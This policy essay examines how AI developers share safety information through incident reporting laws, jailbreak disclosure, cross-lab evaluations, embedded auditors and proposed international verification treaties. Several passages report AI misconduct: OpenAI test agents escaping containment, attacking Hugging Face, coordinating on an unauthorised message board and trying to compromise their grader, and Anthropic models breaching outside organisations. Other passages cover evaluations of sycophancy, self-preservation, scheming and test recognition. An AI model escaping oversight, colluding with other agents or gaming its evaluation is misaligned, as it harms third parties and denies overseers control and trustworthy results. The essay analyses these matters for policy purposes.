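The Forum distinguishes its voluntary exchange from incident reporting, in which a developer notifies an authority that a defined event has happened. California, New York and the European Union all have incident reporting rules. Whether the rules cover a developer depends mainly on how much computation it used to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in the two American states.

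California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

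New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

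These laws apply to any company that does business where they are in force, including companies that would never join the Forum or that it would not admit. Forum membership also does not closely match who signed the European code. In 2025 Mistral signed the code and xAI signed its safety chapter, though neither is a Forum member, while Meta, which is a member, refused to sign.

Rivals learn very little from each other's reports, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymous yearly summary, starting in 2027. This confidentiality removes most opportunities for free-riding, but it also denies every developer access to the others' reports, including developers that report faithfully. If a company reports a fault that its competitors' models share, the competitors may hear nothing until the summary appears, and the summary may contain too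 little detail for them to act on.

An authority could do better by issuing its own warnings without the company's name or sensitive details. INPO does something similar with its members' equipment failures. Governments may also pass on lessons less formally. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert. Testers who find a weakness in one company's model will presumably look for it in the next company's, so xAI may benefit indirectly from what they learned by testing a Forum member's model.

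The Forum warns that compulsory reporting can discourage voluntary sharing, because companies would "rationally limit what they share" if telling the pool about a near miss triggered a duty to tell a regulator. It wants narrow definitions of an incident and enough time to analyse one before reporting. Narrow definitions have some merit, because a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and a narrow definition would also let them avoid embarrassing disclosures.

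### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran hacking tests on about 1,200 AI agents, programs that use a model to take actions on a computer. Holland & Knight reports that the agents escaped from the closed environment meant to contain them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and data. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

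Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own.

Other developers learned from this that supposedly isolated agents could contact one another and cooperate on a large scale, and that an agent may attack the testing system as well as the problem it was set. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Any company running similar tests could check its own barriers and logs for the same problems without first suffering an incident or paying for the investigation. In the model's terms, L was 1 for these findings.

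It is harder to say how much disclosure hurt OpenAI. In response to the incident, the company paused part of its training, slowed other development and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra, but a responsible company would have done this even if nobody else had known. The drawbacks of publicity came later. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the breach. That month, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, cited the incident in an essay arguing that the industry had inadequate safeguards and should slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the call on the day the essay appeared, so he evidently did not take it as an attack on his company.

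OpenAI also had little chance of keeping the incident quiet. The victim had noticed the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew who was responsible, much as the exporters in Dai's account of trade treaties can raise the alarm themselves. A company whose agents misbehaved entirely inside its own network would face no such pressure to disclose. The July incident is therefore weak evidence that developers will volunteer bad news, though the reports went into far more detail than an admission of responsibility required.

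SB 53 might not have led to a report either. Nobody died or was injured, so the attack would not count as a loss of control under California's definition. It might count as deception of the developer, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely escaped, and whether the risk of catastrophe had grown. Because the state keeps such reports confidential, the public might not know whether OpenAI had filed one.

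Ten days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the earliest breach dated from April. Reuters reported a fourth disclosure by Anthropic in September. The timing suggests the news from OpenAI led Anthropic to search its records, or at least to publish what it found.

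The press covered the first three breaches only after Anthropic's announcement, so there is no visible sign that journalists forced the disclosure. But Anthropic had also breached real organisations, any of which might have gone public as Hugging Face did, and a company that expects to be found out has good reason to speak first. The evidence that openness had spread would be stronger if developers had begun to publish incidents that harmed no outsider and that nobody else could have detected.

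### Which developers are open

The Future of Life Institute's broader index used ten indicators to grade companies on information sharing. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. The five companies outside the Forum received a D or a D−. The graders had no access to the Forum's pool, so even the best grades reflect only the openness that outsiders could observe.

The three most open companies all belong to the Forum, but this does not show that membership made them open, because the Forum admits only companies that already publish their safety guidelines. Meta's grade is also closer to those of nonmembers than to those of other members, so membership doesn't guarantee much disclosure to anyone outside the Forum.

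Developers sometimes publish a method while keeping the dangerous details private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, open for comment until 21 December 2026, presents a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It combines scores for how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic has also shared a draft scale. Any developer, including one that has contributed nothing, can use the Forum's scale to decide what to fix first, but the jailbreaks themselves stay within the information-sharing group.

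AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that independent researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. They want to contribute and cannot, which is the opposite of free-riding. A common reporting address, with a promise not to sue people who use it in good faith, would probably bring in more information than another rule about who may read the pool.

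### Whether to warn companies that contribute nothing

The strongest reason to share with outsiders is that an attacker can choose the easiest model to misuse. The research group FAR.AI tested what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The subtitle of its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", which is somewhat exaggerated because a weakly protected model can do less damage if it is also less capable. But Meserole told Congress that the leading American models were only about four to six months ahead of foreign ones, compared with 12 to 18 months in the past. A safeguard that works at six companies gives limited protection if a seventh offers nearly the same capability without it.

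Members of a sharing arrangement would also suffer if a company outside it caused a disaster, as other chemical companies did after Bhopal. A terrorist attack planned with one company's model would probably bring tighter regulation for all AI developers.

However, free warnings give outsiders less reason to join, and the information may help a competitor or an adversary. Meserole's testimony treats distillation by foreign rivals as a security threat, and US authorities have alleged that leading Chinese developers have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. A company that practises distillation could use a report on how to detect it to avoid being caught.

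Suppose the six members know of a flaw that is about to cause an accident at an outside company. A warning would save that company 10, each member 2 and the public 30, but each member would lose 1 in competitive advantage. If the members give the warning unconditionally, each gains 1. If they demand that the outsider join first and it agrees, they also receive its reports, worth 3 to each member, so each gains 4. If it refuses, the members withhold the warning and nobody gains.

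The members do better by insisting on membership if they think the outsider is more than 25% likely to agree. A free warning is worth 10 to the outsider, 6 to the members and 30 to bystanders, or 46 in all. If joining exposes the outsider to a loss of 5, a successful demand is worth 5 + 24 + 30 = 59, so insisting is better overall only if the chance of agreement is above about 78%. Between 25% and 78%, the members would withhold a warning even though giving it would be better overall. The numbers are invented, but this gap will exist whenever bystanders bear much of the harm, and the members cannot be expected to close it unprompted.

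The pool could send urgent warnings to every company whose models are probably affected, as a cyber-threat centre could, but reserve test data, intelligence on attackers and reports on unreleased capabilities for members that share their own. The Forum plans to begin sharing with other frontier companies, which would be a natural opportunity to try this.

A warning can only help a developer that can act on it. Several of the developers outside the arrangement release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't repair copies on other people's computers, and users can remove the safeguards themselves. A warning about a jailbreak is of little use to these companies after release, although it could still influence the next model. xAI and others run models on their own servers, so an early warning could help them prevent harm the same day.

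## Outside audits of AI developers

In the summer of 2025, two members of the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic and OpenAI, went beyond exchanging warnings and tested each other's models. Each company let its competitor run the competitor's internal safety tests on its released models and publish the results, which both did on 27 August.

### What the two companies found

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, whistleblowing, willingness to help with misuse, and ability to undermine the tests and oversight meant to control them. The tests used simulated situations, with some of the safeguards around the models switched off. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason through a problem before answering, behaved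 about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, and every model from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy.

OpenAI (2025) tested how well Anthropic's Claude models follow instructions in the right order of authority, resist jailbreaks, and avoid inventing facts, and whether they scheme, which means secretly working against the people in charge. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On the hardest factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which prevented errors but made the models less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Neither company's models were consistently better on scheming.

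A developer that took part in neither exercise could read both reports for free and learn which faults to look for, and that a chat model without extended reasoning might need more protection against misuse. VentureBeat turned the results into advice for businesses on testing GPT-5. But an outside developer could not learn from the reports whether its own model had the same faults. The findings also became dated quickly, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the reports came out, and it said the new model was much less sycophantic.

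The earlier model omits a private benefit of inspection. Published findings about others reach everyone, so L is 1, but only a developer that submits to testing gets an outsider's list of its own faults. This gives a developer some reason to accept an audit even if it can read everyone else's findings without one.

### The promises of September 2026

Until recently, outside testers often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, and the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo, which carries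 out such tests itself, wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting "embedded" evaluators of this kind, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI followed on 22 September with more detailed principles, which included time for a developer to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

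More than 100 researchers and practitioners had meanwhile signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking all frontier developers to take part. They wanted each company to admit several organisations that it neither owned nor did other significant business with. The letter links to posts on the subject by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, as well as Amodei and Altman.

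The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, brought in more companies on looser terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes their pledge to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and the quoted wording does not specify how much the auditor may see, who pays or what the public learns. A company could plausibly keep this pledge while giving an auditor far less than Altman had promised.

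### What METR may see and publish at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

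Anthropic cannot veto reports by METR, an outside evaluator. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic offers evaluators three sets of terms, and METR has the best, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators on the middle terms see less than METR but can also publish without approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has the most limited terms and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

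In September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, the consultancy's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. That appears to breach the open letter's condition on commercial ties. Anthropic also chose METR, which fits that condition better.

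The first published result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which appeared on 5 November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

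METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but must trust METR on much of the reasoning.

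An earlier pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, needed less secrecy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. The November assessment dealt with how Anthropic does its research, which competitors would especially like to know. If other deep audits follow the November pattern, companies will give evaluators more access while showing the public less of the evidence. Coe and Vaynman's neutral inspector similarly reports on compliance without passing on secrets.

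### The narrower terms at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

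The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and saved versions of unfinished models, which is far more than testers of a finished product usually get. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which welcomed the programme, argued that it did not meet Altman's pledge, and the terms support that argument. METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

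Apollo also has limited freedom to use what OpenAI employees say. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before talking substantively with them. It cannot publish information from any employee discussion unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

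These rules came shortly after OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever was right, the dismissals may make employees reluctant to volunteer bad news to an assessor.

OpenAI told its critics that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to meet other staff. By the end of November it had signed the agreements, but the reports were still to come. Anthropic was ahead in the access it had granted and already had a published assessment.

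Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had all signed the accord, but no comparable programme at any of them was publicly known by then. Google and Meta had at least taken part in METR's pilot early in the year. Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not sign the accord. Their models may still be tested, but none of these companies has made even the accord's loose promise of an outside auditor.

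### What an unaudited developer gains

Anyone can read METR's estimate of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A competitor can use the estimate to judge how quickly it needs to move, or to plan for the risks of automating its own research. It can also copy the methods METR published in October for assessing a model's behaviour and how the model is monitored. This material is public, but any claim that a particular unaudited developer has used it is an inference.

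Evaluators may also carry knowledge from one company to another. Reuters reported that the companies feared this and had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could at least learn at one what questions to ask at the other. Knowledge carried this way would benefit another audited company rather than one that admits no evaluators. Strict barriers would protect secrets but make qualified evaluators, who are already scarce, harder to find.

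An unaudited developer may also benefit from the public trust that audits of other developers create. Someone who hears that outside experts now work inside AI companies may assume that they work inside all of them, much as investors could assume that every auditor of a US-listed company was open to inspection. There is no direct evidence of this effect in AI. In 2025, the companies hoped for the opposite effect and said that testing each other's models would help businesses choose between them.

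Suppose that the published findings of other developers' audits are worth 3 to a developer, that finding the faults in its own models through an audit is worth 4, and that submitting to the audit costs 6. The developer gets 3 + 4 − 6 = 1 if it accepts and 3 if it refuses, so it refuses. If customers preferred audited developers enough to bring in another 3, accepting would be worth 4 and the developer would agree. But if audits instead raise trust in the whole industry, the developer gets that benefit even if it refuses.

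Voluntary audits might also weaken the case for compulsory rules, and every developer would benefit from that, including those that no outsider has examined. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would not interfere with the companies. His praise shows that voluntary efforts are used to argue against regulation, though he might have opposed regulation without them.

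Outside audits can also increase pressure for regulation. METR's report on Anthropic prompted concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field are calling for new rules. Anthropic has not offered its audits as a substitute for law. Its chief executive, Amodei, had already argued for regulation in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder, he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. The claim that audits protect unaudited companies from regulation is therefore the weakest part of the free-riding argument, at least so far.

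### What stays with the audited

Bad publicity is the best-documented disadvantage of accepting outside audits. In May 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report (METR 2026). Anthropic had argued there that the risk from its models automating research was low, and METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. A company that publishes no risk report, or lets no outsider review it, avoids such criticism. OpenAI's announcement in November produced a hostile headline in Mother Jones before the assessors had published anything. Some of this criticism was deserved, but journalists have less to write about when a developer makes no promises.

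The fear of exposing secrets is equally well documented, in Anthropic's redactions and in the negotiations over publication. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. There is no public evidence that an embedded evaluator has passed a trade secret to a competitor.

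The idea that outside audits delay releases is mostly an inference. Evaluators need computing power, explanations from busy researchers and time to examine a model, all of which could slow its release. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly attributed a late release to an embedded evaluator, and both have promoted such evaluations partly as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. An audit that could never delay a release would burden the developer little, but it is hard to see how it could prevent a dangerous release.

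Evaluators bear some of the cost. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which helps protect their independence. Donors would then pay for knowledge that every developer can use.

### Illinois and California

A law can change the developer's decision in the example by penalizing refusal. A penalty of 3 would reduce the value of refusing from 3 to 0, and accepting would then be better even though the audit would still cost more than the value of what it revealed. American regulators gained access to the files of Chinese audit firms by threatening a much larger penalty, exclusion from stock markets.

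Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers above a revenue threshold, starting in 2028. Unlike the White House accord, the law does not depend on companies choosing to sign, so it can cover large developers such as Microsoft and Amazon if they meet its definition. It also applies both to companies that have already admitted evaluators and to their less willing competitors, who would lose some of the advantage of keeping evaluators out.

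California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act limit certain duties to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, Lawfare reported. Revenue is a convenient criterion, but it doesn't measure danger. The threshold easily covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but it could miss a young company with a powerful model and few customers, or one that gives its models away. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, but DeepSeek's may not reach it. Regardless of revenue, a state would struggle to enforce an audit against a foreign developer that does no business there.

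There is a reasonable case for exempting small companies, because an audit costs a start-up proportionately more than it costs Google. According to Lawfare, however, start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the burden of complying. For free-riding, it matters whether an exempt company is too weak to do much harm or only too new to have much revenue. A test that considered computing power or measured capabilities as well as revenue would better distinguish the two.

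California's AB 1405 applies to auditors rather than developers and has them enrol in a state registry. It directly affects organisations such as METR, Apollo and Accenture if they carry out the audits it covers. A registry cannot by itself make DeepSeek, xAI or any other developer accept an audit, but it could make other laws work better. Illinois's rule, for example, depends on qualified auditors being available, and developers currently choose their own evaluators. A company told to find an independent auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one, and public records about auditors would make that easier to notice.

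### Whether compulsory audits would be shallower

METR obtained its access at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic's employees can speak to METR's team almost as freely as to colleagues, and METR has broad, though not unlimited, latitude to investigate the problems it finds. Critics of compulsory audits can argue that no statute would produce this kind of access. Legislators have to specify in advance what an auditor may demand, in terms that suit companies that work in different ways. A developer that admits an auditor only because the law requires it has reason to let its lawyers answer the questions and to hand over no more than it must.

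Responsible Care gives the argument some support, since its compulsory audits checked procedures but did not discernibly cut emissions. An AI audit that mainly compared a company's conduct with its own written safety policy could fail in the same way, because a company with a weak policy could pass. An annual visit would also miss much of what happens between visits. Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026, and the Hugging Face attack arose partway through development.

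Compulsory inspections can still be thorough. The PCAOB has deep access to audit firms because it has legal powers and firms face a penalty for refusing. An AI law could give auditors the right to interview employees privately and examine models during training, and protect employees who speak to them. These powers would affect the depth of an audit more than whether the developer had invited the auditor.

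Voluntary audits are not reliably deep either. OpenAI promised employee-like access in September but offered narrower access in November, and nobody could compel it to offer more. Anthropic's arrangement gives more access, but a future management could end it, perhaps after an especially damaging report. A legal minimum would limit how far developers could reduce access, while still allowing METR to continue its deeper work. However, companies might treat the minimum as enough and stop inviting deeper audits. INPO's experience is mildly reassuring because nuclear operators accept its reviews as well as the regulator's, though they are under more pressure to do so than AI developers are.

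Even a fairly shallow compulsory audit could be worth having if it reached companies that voluntary audits do not. A routine audit of Anthropic might add little to what METR already knows, but the same audit of a company that no outsider has examined could quickly find an unmonitored system or a missing safeguard.

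## Proposed international agreements on AI: who would see the inspection findings

Illinois can order an audit of a developer that does business in the state, but sending auditors into a data centre in China would require an agreement between governments, and none exists. Researchers have drafted a complete agreement and worked out how inspectors might check compliance. Their designs specify who would receive the findings, but nobody knows how governments would behave after signing.

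### What inspectors would look for

Most designs concentrate on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that are expensive and use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that a state's declared uses of large computing sites follow the rules and checking that it has no undeclared sites or uses. Inspectors could rely on security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors that measure power use and similar signals. They could also rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The methods that depend on people could start fairly soon, but a determined state could probably evade the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems.

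Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that in-person inspections can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras today, whereas a chip that reports its own location needs better protection against tampering. But an inspector sees the building, the equipment and perhaps the staff, while the chip might reveal only its rough position. States that signed an agreement soon would therefore have to accept inspections at the stage when they reveal the most.

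### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete treaty of 15 articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty.

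The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for the EU's rules on the most capable models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Each member updates a register of its clusters every 90 days, including the chips' serial numbers where available.

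The United States and China would run the arrangement as the first members of an Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body and be able to veto that body's decisions. Council members would also fund the body's regular budget, so other states would owe no dues but would accept the same monitoring.

### Who would read what

Under Article X, the technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. It could not filter or withhold anything. Inspectors from both countries would also be present at every monitored training run, in any member state, and either country's inspectors could refuse to let the run start.

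Other members have no comparable right. The council may invite selected members to its discussions and show them relevant secrets. A member that suspects another can ask it for an explanation, which is due within five days, and can then ask the council for help and "appropriate information". The technical body may summarise the results of its tests on models, and its director may tell members or the public more if that might reduce the risk of extinction. Members may also help monitor one another's chip sites, so a government with capable inspectors could learn something first-hand.

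In the simple model, an insider's main reward is the (m − 1)b it gets from reading about the others. An ordinary member of this agreement would get little from that. Scher and colleagues would instead reward members with easier access to AI chips. Sales between members would have a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial.

Several articles protect secrets. Inspectors at a training run may not take away data or storage devices, and the technical body's access to training data must be supervised and logged. Sensitive sites can have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. In a challenge inspection, the team may give the council only information relevant to the agreement. But these limits apply mostly when inspectors collect information. Once the technical body has it, it goes to Washington and Beijing under Article X. Models seem to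 be an exception, because Article XIII denies members access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees.

No article in the draft expressly forbids the United States or China to pass findings to a friendly state. The draft's ban on members sharing prohibited research would cover some of the most dangerous material, but probably not a data centre's location or how heavily its owner uses it. The Open Skies Treaty limited its images to members and to the treaty's purposes, but Russia wanted further guarantees.

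### Challenge inspections

A member with credible information about a suspicious site could request a challenge inspection. If the council agreed, the state concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The requesting and inspected states would both need to approve the inspectors, and no state would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

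The council decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception when the suspicious site belongs to a council member. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of itself while still reading the results of everyone else's. They would not escape scrutiny altogether, since each would have inspectors at the other's declared sites. But challenge inspections exist mainly to find undeclared sites, and there the veto matters. (No single council member could block an inspection under the test-ban treaty.)

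Past agreements suggest that states prefer to give this kind of inspection to a common body. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 31 agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In larger agreements, they did so under 53% of the mechanisms, and a body set up by the treaty or an existing outside body carried out the rest. Common bodies carried out only 21% of all the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 that involved challenges.

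Inspectors from a common body also had access to a whole area more often, while states inspecting each other concentrated on particular items. A plausible reason is that a host would rather have a neutral official than a rival's officer walk around a large site. The comparison includes only 13 challenge mechanisms, and because it counts provisions, it does not show which kind of inspector caught more cheating.

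A common body can also give each member only the findings that member needs. Scher and colleagues propose such a body but give up this advantage by making it send everything to the United States and China. They reason that each government would insist on checking compliance for itself, which is probably right.

### What a leaver takes with it

A member may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. If it later works towards superintelligence, the other members may take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes.

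The withdrawal article does not require a departing state to return or destroy the findings it has received. It also does not end access during the notice period, so the United States or China could announce its withdrawal and keep reading findings about the other members for a year. Requiring deletion would help only a little, because nobody could prove that no copy remained, and analysts would still remember what they had read.

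Some of the information would soon be out of date. Suppose each year's findings are worth 9 when they arrive and lose half their value every year. A long-standing member would hold a stock worth about 18. If it left, that stock would still be worth 9 a year after its last delivery. For that first year, the effect is the same as a leak rate of one half, even if nobody passes the former member any new findings. A list of chips would lose value faster than this, and a training method more slowly.

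Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. These switches would disable the hardware of a country that withdrew, but the country would keep what it had learned. The best protection is to collect less information, as the draft does by keeping training data on site.

An ordinary member that withdrew would take few inspection findings with it, because it would have received few. The two states that receive all the findings pose the danger, and they are also the hardest to hold to the terms of withdrawal. Either would be very unlikely to dismantle its data centres because a treaty it was leaving required it to.

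### States that never join

States that stayed out and refused inspection would still get the agreement's main benefit, because everyone would be safer if the members succeeded in preventing superintelligence. Members cannot exclude outsiders from that benefit, so the draft would have them withhold chips and chip-making equipment instead.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar bargain. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is concentrated enough for this to work, because many of its steps have only one to three companies each. By comparison, each item of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

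This resembles the American threat to stop trading in Chinese companies' shares, since the members would control something a reluctant government wants. It would work best on countries that import all their chips and less well on China, which has an emerging chip industry, though both the United States and China are supposed to be founding members of the draft agreement.

Outsiders could also get around the restriction by renting computing power in a member country, although the technical body would monitor its use. Better methods could also reduce the number of chips they need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a task that takes 1,000 chips today would take about four chips five years from now. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, but outsiders would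 not have agreed to those restrictions.

### How the exit affects the decision to join

A government may hesitate to accept limits on AI if it cannot tell when they will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares conditions for relaxing the limits or leaving the agreement. He grades them on how accurately they track the real risk, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether earlier treaties offer good precedents. Sovereignty bears most directly on joining, because states are more willing to join if they can see a way out. The grades below are Finke's, and the last column is partly inferred from his arguments.

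| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Likely effect on joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all members must consent to end the limits | Medium | Low | Deters states that may change their minds |
| Fixed time limit, then a vote | Low | Medium | Makes the commitment easier to accept |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Reassures states that fear being overtaken |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | Helps a little, but a saboteur could prolong the limits |
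| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | Deters states that do not want a powerful new rival |
| Enough progress in preparing for AI's risks | High | Medium | Attracts worried states, but others may distrust the judges |
| Conditions that members settle later | Not graded | High | Lets states join before they agree on the details |

Finke recommends limits that would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when members could safely relax them. If the members could not agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A member could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

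He bases the notice period for withdrawal on how quickly an outsider could catch up. The fastest completed data centre of the relevant kind took about four months to build, so a member bound for longer than that might fall behind. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would omit the withdrawal clause. Capable outsiders therefore weaken the agreement for everyone, even if they never read an inspection report.

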